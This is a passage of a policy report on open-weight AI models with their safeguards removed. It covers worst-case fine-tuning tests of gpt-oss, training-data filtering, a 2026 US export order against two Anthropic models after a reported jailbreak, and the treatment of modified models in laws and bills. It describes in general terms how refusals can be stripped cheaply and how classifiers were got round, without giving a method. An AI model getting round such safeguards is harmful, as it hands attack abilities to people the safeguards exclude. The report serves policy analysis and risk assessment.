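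The modified gpt-oss did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and worse on the others. It matched o3 on average in a set of outside tests, but trailed it throughout the cybersecurity tests. None of the models could complete an attack in a simulated computer network without hints. gpt-oss added a little to the biology capability already available from other open-weight models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model did not reach the High level in either field.

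The study used limited specialist training data and simple supporting tools, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. The researchers did not give rival open models the same extra training, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack. OpenAI was also judging a product it wanted to release, although it published much more about its method than other developers had.

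The result is also getting old. In July 2025, a month before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI was already treating one of its closed products as High in biology. Open models have been less than a year behind closed ones, so a reassuring test from August 2025 is weak evidence about the strongest open models of late 2026. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at the same pace.

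*A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a later test, in which the American AI company Thinking Machines assessed its Inkling models. The company trained versions to comply with harmful requests and found that they offered no help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons beyond what existing open models offered. The post gives no scores, so outsiders cannot judge how close the comparison was. Thinking Machines acknowledges that Inkling was not among the most capable models and that its approach will have to change as its models improve. It cites Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos Preview, which in April 2026 had found thousands of unknown software flaws, as an example of the capabilities an open model might one day make available to everyone.

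Both companies relied partly on *marginal risk*, the danger a release adds beyond that already posed by existing models and other technology. This is a sensible way to judge one release, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already online. American officials reasoned similarly when they stopped controlling published encryption software. But Bengio and colleagues warn in their 2026 report that small increases can add up. If each release raised some measure of risk by 10 per cent, ten releases would multiply it by about 2.6, even though each might have passed the test. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well.

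Tse and colleagues propose that open models should trigger concern at a lower level of capability than closed ones, because a closed model's provider can rely on filters and monitoring to prevent some misuse.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that there has been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models so far, and cautions against treating this as evidence of safety. The absence of such misuse is some evidence about the models released to date, and it fits the test results, but it is much weaker evidence about stronger models.

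### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Filtering hazardous material out of the training data could make conversion harder, because an attacker would then need suitable data, as well as computing time, to teach the model the subject.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. One filter searched for suspicious terms and discarded every document it flagged, about 8 per cent of the main training set. Another version used a small AI model to review some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

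The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. The models were still resistant after 10,000 steps, more than ten times the resistance provided by safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia articles quickly undid those added safeguards, but it did not restore the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

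Even this attack needed little computing, about 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that getting good data may be the main obstacle. The biology text they used came from a research project whose datasets and tests had cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. They estimate that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help. That would be a large increase from $200, but nobody has measured how much data an attacker would need.

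Filtering has several other limits:

- **It doesn't stop a model from using information it is given.** The filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. An added safeguard helped with this, but no combination of defences survived both fine-tuning and supplied passages.
- **It works for knowledge better than for behaviour.** Filtering out toxic text does not reliably produce a model that refuses to write it, probably because a model needs no specialised facts to be abusive.
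- **The tests were modest.** O'Brien and colleagues used small models, with much weaker abilities than commercial ones, and measured their knowledge with quiz questions that stood in for dangerous tasks.

Filtering seemed less effective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. The company filtered out hazardous biology text and roughly halved the data from several other biology collections. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same cuts. The two models did about equally well in biology. Half the data on a subject may be enough for a model to learn it, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove almost all of it. Casper and colleagues conclude that success may depend on the details of the filter, which most developers do not publish.

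Rathi and Radford (2026) found in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that filtering training data became more effective as models grew. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and removed individual words and phrases about it. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead was equivalent to only about a 30-fold reduction in computing power. The largest model had just 1.8 billion parameters, so applying the trend to leading models requires a large extrapolation.

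Cybersecurity may be the hardest subject to filter. Programmers need much of the same knowledge to fix software flaws that attackers need to exploit them, and Casper and colleagues list separating the two as an unsolved problem. Thinking Machines adds that a model with strong general reasoning might deduce some of what its developer removed. Filtering is therefore more promising for biology, where many of the dangerous details are specific experimental findings that are hard for a model to deduce.

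### Why people want unrestricted models

Security researchers have good reasons to want a model that does not refuse. A tester may need working attack code to show that a flaw is real, but a model with refusal training may mistake the request for an attack and refuse it. Tse and colleagues note that defenders can run open models on their own computers when they look for flaws or respond to a break-in, without depending on a few outside providers. Simulated attacks are also more realistic when testers use the same modified models as attackers. Some of the cybersecurity tools in the 10a Labs count may serve these purposes, but public descriptions rarely reveal who uses them or why.

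Other defensive work needs modified weights but not necessarily a model that never refuses. Thinking Machines cites the winners of a US government cybersecurity contest, who fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. OpenAI turned gpt-oss into models that check text against a safety policy. A control on every derivative of an open-weight model would cover both projects.

Thinking Machines suggests that a company let vetted defenders fine-tune a model on the company's servers before releasing the weights. This would suit some researchers, but not those who must keep sensitive data on their own premises or who need to examine the weights directly. Researchers relied largely on open weights to learn how shallow refusal training is.

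Worst-case testing requires building a model without refusals, so a rule against making such models would stop developers from finding out how dangerous their releases could become. OpenAI never released its modified versions of gpt-oss, so a rule against publishing such models would not have affected its study.

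## January 2025 to July 2026: US export controls reach AI models

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued the first US export control on AI models as part of the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule dealt with advanced chips, but it also added an entry for model weights, 4E091, to the Commerce Control List. The entry excluded open-weight models, and the government never enforced it. Seventeen months after issuing the rule, the government restricted two AI models by sending their developer a letter instead.

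### The AI Diffusion Rule

The new entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. It used the amount of computing as a proxy for capability, as the MTCR's rules use range and payload.

BIS also tied the entry to the best open-weight model, which would have kept the threshold from becoming outdated the way the MTCR's has. The text, in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), excludes any closed model trained with less computing than it would take to match the most advanced published model on widely used benchmarks. Each better open-weight model could therefore remove some closed models from control. This applies the idea of marginal risk to export control. The exclusion holds no matter who published the open model, so a Chinese company could have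 loosened an American control by releasing a strong one.

Sending controlled weights to any country required a licence. BIS would presume denial for companies headquartered outside the United States and 18 partner countries, such as Japan and Germany. Companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country could receive weights without an individual licence if they stored them in a secure enough facility, and they could let their regular foreign employees work with the weights. The entry also covered weights trained abroad on chips subject to US export controls, including versions later fine-tuned or compressed.

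Safeguards made no difference to how BIS classified a model. A closed model and a copy without its refusal training would have fallen under the same entry, as launch vehicles and missiles do in the MTCR Annex. The rule limited fine-tuning only by the amount of computation. Foreign data centres with BIS's approval could fine-tune a controlled model using no more than 25 per cent of the operations used in the original training.

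Removing a model's refusals would take far less computing than that limit. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model on ten million tokens would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a millionth of 10²⁶. Regulators can therefore use a limit on computing to identify people who are building a substantially new model, but not people who are removing the safeguards from an existing one.

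The same conditions allowed data centres to offer access to AI models over the internet. BIS would have prohibited this only if the United States placed equivalent restrictions on domestic computing. In January 2025, BIS therefore controlled the possession of a model's weights but not the use of a hosted model.

The rule also let developers publish model weights without a licence. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, quotes BIS's explanation that the benefits of this "currently outweigh the risks". The strongest models were closed and the rule would have restricted their export, so the essay goes too far in calling the rule largely symbolic because of its exemptions. But a developer could have ended the control on its own model by publishing the weights.

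### A rule on the books that nobody enforced

The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told enforcement officials to ignore the rule.

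The government announced that it would repeal the rule but did not do so, although many accounts say it did. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's auditors, found a year later that the department had not taken the steps needed for a repeal. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. The auditors also decided that the policy of not enforcing it was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

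An entry for the weights of advanced closed models therefore formally existed in June 2026, when the Commerce Department decided to restrict two such models. The department did not use it. Using it would have meant reviving a policy that the administration had condemned, and would not have restricted ordinary customers' access anyway, because they never receive the weights.

### One model, two products

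On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public. It had trained the model to decline dangerous requests, and it used *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check each exchange, to block requests and answers that might help an attacker. It set the classifiers to also block many probably harmless requests.

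Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Other users got the version with strong safeguards, so the company was already running its own two-tier system based on trust.

Amazon researchers then reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Its main order, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to obtain an individual licence before exporting either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened the company with criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply.

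These regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order also applied to Anthropic's own staff, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule would have exempted regular employees of American companies. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on foreign employees might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

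Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. The shutdown also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the two models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

The order surprised the industry partly because President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI only ten days earlier. The executive order set up voluntary testing before release and, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted, explicitly avoided a licensing regime.

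### How an "is informed" letter works

Lutnick's order was an *"is informed" letter*. End-use rules usually depend on what the exporter knows. With this kind of letter, BIS tells a particular company that certain exports carry an unacceptable risk, and the company then needs a licence for them regardless of what it knew before. The requirement takes effect immediately, without a published draft or public comment.

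The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The department keeps the letters confidential and often follows them with a public rule. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told a House committee in July that a letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Those departments had not reviewed this letter.

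Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was § 744.22 of the export regulations, an end-use rule about military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

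The order was much broader than the second provision suggests. It required a licence for every foreign person, including Canadians and Britons with no link to any intelligence service. Lutnick named two products instead of setting a technical threshold, so a rival model with exactly the same abilities remained uncontrolled.

A government can act within hours by naming a product, but other developers learn nothing from it about what might bring them a similar letter. Four members of the House of Representatives raised this on 18 June in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had tested other models, including open-weight ones, to the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restrictions lifted. Because Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon over a separate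 blacklisting, some observers suspected that the government had singled it out. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could instead publish a temporary control with technical parameters, which would apply to every developer.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

The letter of 12 June gave no factual basis for the order, so the government's reasons are known mostly from what officials said afterwards. David Sacks, who had recently left his post as the White House's chief AI adviser, gave the clearest explanation. *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (Tsai, 2026) quotes him as writing that "Fable is Mythos with guardrails." Sacks argued that if the guardrails failed, people who should not have Mythos's hacking abilities would get them, which is the same argument used for controlling launch vehicles as missiles.

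Officials also complained about Anthropic's conduct. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports Sacks's claim that the government asked the company to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable 5, and that the government acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. A White House official called the controls "a last resort". Another official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

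Other reported motives are harder to assess. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with senior officials and that the officials were worried about unauthorised Chinese access. In July, Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had called. He said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body for AI, was responsible for such assessments.

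On the day of the order, Anthropic replied that other public models could do what Amazon had reported. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that outside testers, government bodies and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a *universal jailbreak*, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. Anthropic argued that if recalling a model over a narrow flaw became the general standard, nearly all new releases would stop.

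Anthropic later reported that many weaker models matched Fable 5's findings in Amazon's report, and that every model it tested could reproduce the most advanced result. The tested models included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's own small models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, the reported flaw gave attackers almost no new capability, and requiring a licence for Anthropic's models could not have stopped anyone from using Moonshot's.

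Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government has published no test results that contradict its account. According to Fox Business, officials believed Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the stronger version. Anthropic says the report exposed nothing specific to Mythos. The government's decision to lift the controls after a fairly small technical change fits Anthropic's account better than the officials'.

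The reply does not fully answer Sacks, who was concerned about what would happen if the safeguards failed more completely. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak. A test of what one narrow flaw reveals cannot show how much protection the safeguards will give in a year.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Fable 5's customers receive its answers but not its weights. The order nevertheless treated use by foreign customers as an export, and most lawyers who commented doubted that the law allowed this.

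Rozenshtein distinguished three things the government might have been controlling: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model. The weights fit the law best, since they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would affect only people who can obtain them, mainly some of Anthropic's employees, and not customers.

Export controls could plausibly cover a model's answers. The export regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so working instructions for a controlled hacking tool might qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and identified no controlled item that their answers would help someone make. Most answers from a general-purpose model have nothing to do with hacking, so this theory would justify controls on certain answers but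 hardly a ban on all use.

The remaining possibility is that access counts as an export, but the department's own record weighs against this. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that using software remotely is not an export if the user does not receive the software or its source code. It explained in a 2016 rule that merely having potential access to technology does not count as a release, because the technology has not been revealed. Even giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code is not a deemed export, and a customer of a hosted model receives less than that.

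The House also seems to have thought existing law did not cover remote use. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreigners' remote access to controlled technology. The bill is weaker evidence than BIS's own opinions, because legislators sometimes spell out in a bill a power that an agency already has.

The government's best reply may be that a foreign laboratory can use distillation to copy some of a hosted model's abilities by sending it enough questions, without seeing the weights. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. *Harvard Law Review* answers that engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner object code as releasing the source code. The comparison is legally fair, but it is less reassuring about the risk because distillation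 has become a common way to train models.

The missile rules similarly distinguish between having a rocket and using one. A country can pay for a satellite launch without acquiring the rocket, and the MTCR Annex lists rockets, parts, software and technology but not launches. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes a shift in AI from controlling possession of technology to controlling access to what it can do. The comparison is limited because a launch customer receives one flight to an agreed orbit, while a customer of a hosted model can try it on almost any task.

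The government's theory, if correct, would cover much more than chatbots. Mayer Brown warned that any American company selling AI over the internet might need licences to serve foreign customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* added that a company could unknowingly break the rules if its internal software passed a foreign employee's request to a restricted model.

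### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June, asking a judge to set the order aside. The San Jose company, which makes software for lawyers, had built its product on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian programmers who worked from Canada. It argued, among other things, that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

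The government lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case once access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of the firm's lawyers as saying that companies still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". The case ended somewhat like Bernstein's challenge to the encryption rules, in which the government changed its policy before a court made a final ruling. No judge has decided whether access to a hosted model is an export.

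### How the two models came back

Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick had considered "diversion risks", the chance of the model reaching the wrong people, and found appropriate safeguards in place. He kept the right to change the list at any time. Anthropic described the recipients as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

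Fable 5 stayed under the original order for four more days while Anthropic worked on its safeguards. The company trained a new classifier that it says blocks the behaviour in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

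On 30 June the government withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cites the diversion risks "now presented" by the models and says officials worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and began drafting a common jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

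The government kept the power it had claimed. When a congressman asked in July what would make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary scheme, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at [its] disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

### Which rule applied at each step

Lutnick never stated a general rule for models that differ only in their safeguards, so the reading in this table is an inference from the terms and timing of his letters.

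| Dates in 2026 | Mythos 5 (fewer safeguards) | Fable 5 (strong safeguards) | Apparent basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | No licence requirement; Anthropic chose the users | No licence requirement; open to the public | Anthropic's own judgement |
| 12 to 26 June | Licence for any foreign person | Licence for any foreign person | Both versions treated as one item |
| 26 to 30 June | No licence for listed organisations and their foreign staff | Licence for any foreign person | The user for Mythos 5, the safeguards for Fable 5 |
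| From 30 June | No licence requirement; Anthropic limits access and consults the government | No licence requirement; open to the public with a new classifier | The same two tests, applied informally |

On 12 June the government in effect followed the MTCR's approach to launch vehicles and missiles. Lutnick disregarded any Fable 5 safeguards that someone might get around, just as limits in a rocket's guidance software do not count under the MTCR Annex.

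Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5 despite having fewer safeguards, perhaps because officials applied a different test to each model. They could list the organisations that would use Mythos 5 and decide whether to trust them. Fable 5's users could be anyone, so its release had to depend on how well the safeguards worked.

By 30 June, officials were therefore accepting a software limit as a reason to treat one version more leniently, which the MTCR refuses to do for rockets. The difference makes sense because a rocket's buyer owns the guidance computer and can reprogram it in private, whereas Fable 5's customers cannot access the classifiers and Anthropic can watch for attempts to evade them.

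The government may instead have cared as much about Anthropic's cooperation as about the classifier. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentioned the company's commitment to work with the government on standards for future releases, and officials had complained about its attitude from the start. If cooperation mattered that much, the episode is weaker evidence that officials can run a rule based on the quality of safeguards, since they published neither a standard for Fable 5 to meet nor the results of their tests.

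On either explanation, the settlement was possible because Anthropic hosted both models, so it could withdraw them within hours and later strengthen Fable 5's safeguards for everyone. In the conversion-cost formula, the fix raised *C* even for people who already knew the old way around the safeguards. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, people could have downloaded it for three days before the letter arrived, and the exemption for published information would probably have prevented BIS from controlling the weights.

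## 2024 to December 2026: laws and bills on modified and open-weight models

Once a developer has published a model's weights, a government can regulate only the company that trained the model, whoever modifies it, or whoever passes on copies. Such a law has to settle when a modified copy counts as a new model and who is responsible for it. California's first attempt dealt with copies with their safeguards removed more directly than later laws did, but never took effect.

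### California's "covered model derivatives"

Senate Bill 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, passed the California Senate by 32 votes to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The final version, which the legislature passed in August 2024, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered four kinds of derivative:

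- an unmodified copy of such a model
- a copy that someone had changed after training by means other than fine-tuning
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations
- a copy combined with other software.

Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using more computing power than that, at a cost of over $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on a developer's duties. Otherwise, the original developer remained responsible. It had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. Its safety tests had to account for later modifications. If someone had spent $200 removing the refusals from a covered open-weight model, the original developer would have had to plan for that copy as a derivative.

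Critics thought this would end open releases. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that the bill held developers liable for "harmful modifications and misuse by bad actors" without concrete guidance on which safeguards would protect them. The first objection overstates the text, because a developer that had taken reasonable care would not have broken the law, whatever others did with its model. The second is stronger. Enough fine-tuning can undo any known safeguards, so a court might have decided that the only reasonable way to handle a sufficiently dangerous model was not to publish it. Supporters could answer that this was the right result for such a model, but a developer could not have known beforehand which models a court would consider too dangerous to publish.

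The final bill required developers to be able to shut down their models, but it made one clear concession to open releases by limiting this requirement to copies the developers controlled.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. Many of the models now circulating with their safeguards removed are small enough to run on a laptop and come from originals that the bill would not have covered, which partly supports his argument.

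California's next law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and dropped the category of derivative models. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations on a model, including those used to modify an earlier one. They must publish a safety report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The law does not make them responsible for other people's modifications, and someone who removes a model's safeguards at home uses far too little computing to reach the threshold.

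### The European one-third test

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that trained it. Providers must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses *systemic risk*. The provider of a model that poses systemic risk must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless the model poses systemic risk.

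In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on when someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider. In general, the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission chose computing power as an indication of such a change, so a modifier generally becomes a provider after using more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model.

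For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the line is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Suppose someone removes its refusals with 100 hours of work on a single AI chip, which would cost $200 at a rental price of $2 an hour. Nvidia's A100 chip can perform at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and in practice might manage 40 per cent of that. The modification then uses

100 × 3,600 s × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations,

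about 74,000 times less than the European line. To become a provider, the modifier would have to keep the chip running for more than 800 years.

Other computing thresholds are no better at detecting the removal of refusals.

| Threshold | Operations | Multiple of the 100-hour modification |
|---|---|---|
| EU, if the original used 10²³ operations | 3.3 × 10²² | about 740 |
| EU, if the original used 10²⁵ operations | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | about 74,000 |
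| AI Diffusion Rule's fine-tuning limit, for a model at its threshold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | about 560,000 |
| SB 1047's line for a new covered model | 3 × 10²⁵ | about 670,000 |

The European threshold also rises with the amount of computing used to train the original model. A modifier can therefore do the most to the largest models without taking on any duties, although those are usually the models whose refusals matter most.

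The Commission had sensible reasons for choosing this test. Companies can measure how much computing they use, and thousands of small firms fine-tune models for harmless purposes. A hospital that adapts a model to write medical notes should not have to document it as if it had built the model. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would meet the threshold at first.

The general principle is broader than the computing test. Removing a model's refusals barely affects its capabilities but could significantly change the systemic risk, which the guidelines list separately. A regulator might therefore argue that a person who removes the refusals from a very capable open model becomes a provider, however little computing the work took. The guidelines allow this argument because the computing figure is only indicative, but a modifier who stayed far below the figure could reasonably complain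 that they had no warning.

The European rules for a model's original provider address stripped copies more directly. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, lists a model's vulnerability to guardrail removal among the sources of risk that signatories should consider. A signatory that plans to publish the weights of a systemic-risk model therefore has to consider what a stripped copy could do. As under SB 1047, the developer is responsible before release, when it can still withhold the weights.

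The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act and do not bind the courts. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce the duties on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Federal bills on releasing models

The United States has no federal law on releasing AI models. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal made one early proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill counted an open-source release as deployment and prohibited it unless the developer took part in a federal testing programme. Developers would have had to hand over code, training data and weights on request. The bill relied on a computing threshold, which the Secretary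 of Energy could change only with Congress's approval.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares three larger competing bills proposed by December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

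| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |

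Controls on open-weight models work better before release than after, because publishing the weights is the last step a government can prevent. For these controls to work, testers would have to examine a copy of the model that doesn't refuse requests, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger. The Commerce Secretary could use this authority to make a company switch off a hosted model, but if the model's weights were already published, the Secretary could do little more than make American websites remove them. The announcement does not mention open-weight models.

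The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released the draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law, a delay that Hashim calls the bill's biggest weakness. The delay matters especially for open models. Hedlin (2026) reports in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. If that gap holds, people will be able to download open models that match today's strongest closed models, at least in hacking, about a year before the main rules apply.

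### What the FRONTIER Act's definitions would cover

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists three Republican and two Democratic sponsors for the first version of the bill, among them Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, who has not sponsored the revised bill. The July text left the definition of a modified model to officials, who would have 180 days to write criteria for what counts as a "substantial" modification, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). They could choose a test based on computing, as the Commission did, or one based on changes in behaviour.

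Either test would probably apply only to large companies. The bill's main duties fall on "large frontier developers", defined by computing, revenue and spending, and officials could raise those thresholds, according to the summary. A covered company might have to reassess its own model after a substantial modification, but an individual who removed that model's refusals would still be far below every threshold.

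Several definitions in the July bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), closely follow SB 53. Both texts list unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised modification of them, as a "critical safety incident". SB 53 counts such an event only if it leads to death or injury, but the federal bill omits this condition. The wider definition works well for the theft of a closed model but poorly for open-weight models. Their licences usually allow users to modify the weights, so removing a model's refusals would often be an authorised modification. A developer could forbid this in the licence, which would arguably make the same act an incident, but the developer might never learn that it had happened.

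Both texts also exclude some harms from the definition of catastrophic risk. A developer need not count information a model gives out if the public can already get it in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", such as a textbook. Developers therefore could not excuse a dangerous release by pointing to a rival open-weight model that gives the same answers. This is close to the opposite of the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have freed closed models from control once an open model matched them. It also avoids the problem of small increases in risk adding up over many releases.

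The bill also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute". This would protect the developer of a model that a criminal used only to tidy up working malware. The developer would have less protection if a copy whose refusals somebody else had removed wrote the malware, because the developer supplied the ability to write it. The text does not settle whether that copy would still be the developer's model.

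### Suing the developer

Liability law could cover copies stripped of their safeguards without any licensing system, since a court would decide after the harm who should pay. The original developer, the person who removed the refusals, whoever compressed and reposted the copy, and the user may all have contributed to the harm. Victims will usually want to sue the developer, because the others are often anonymous or have no money.

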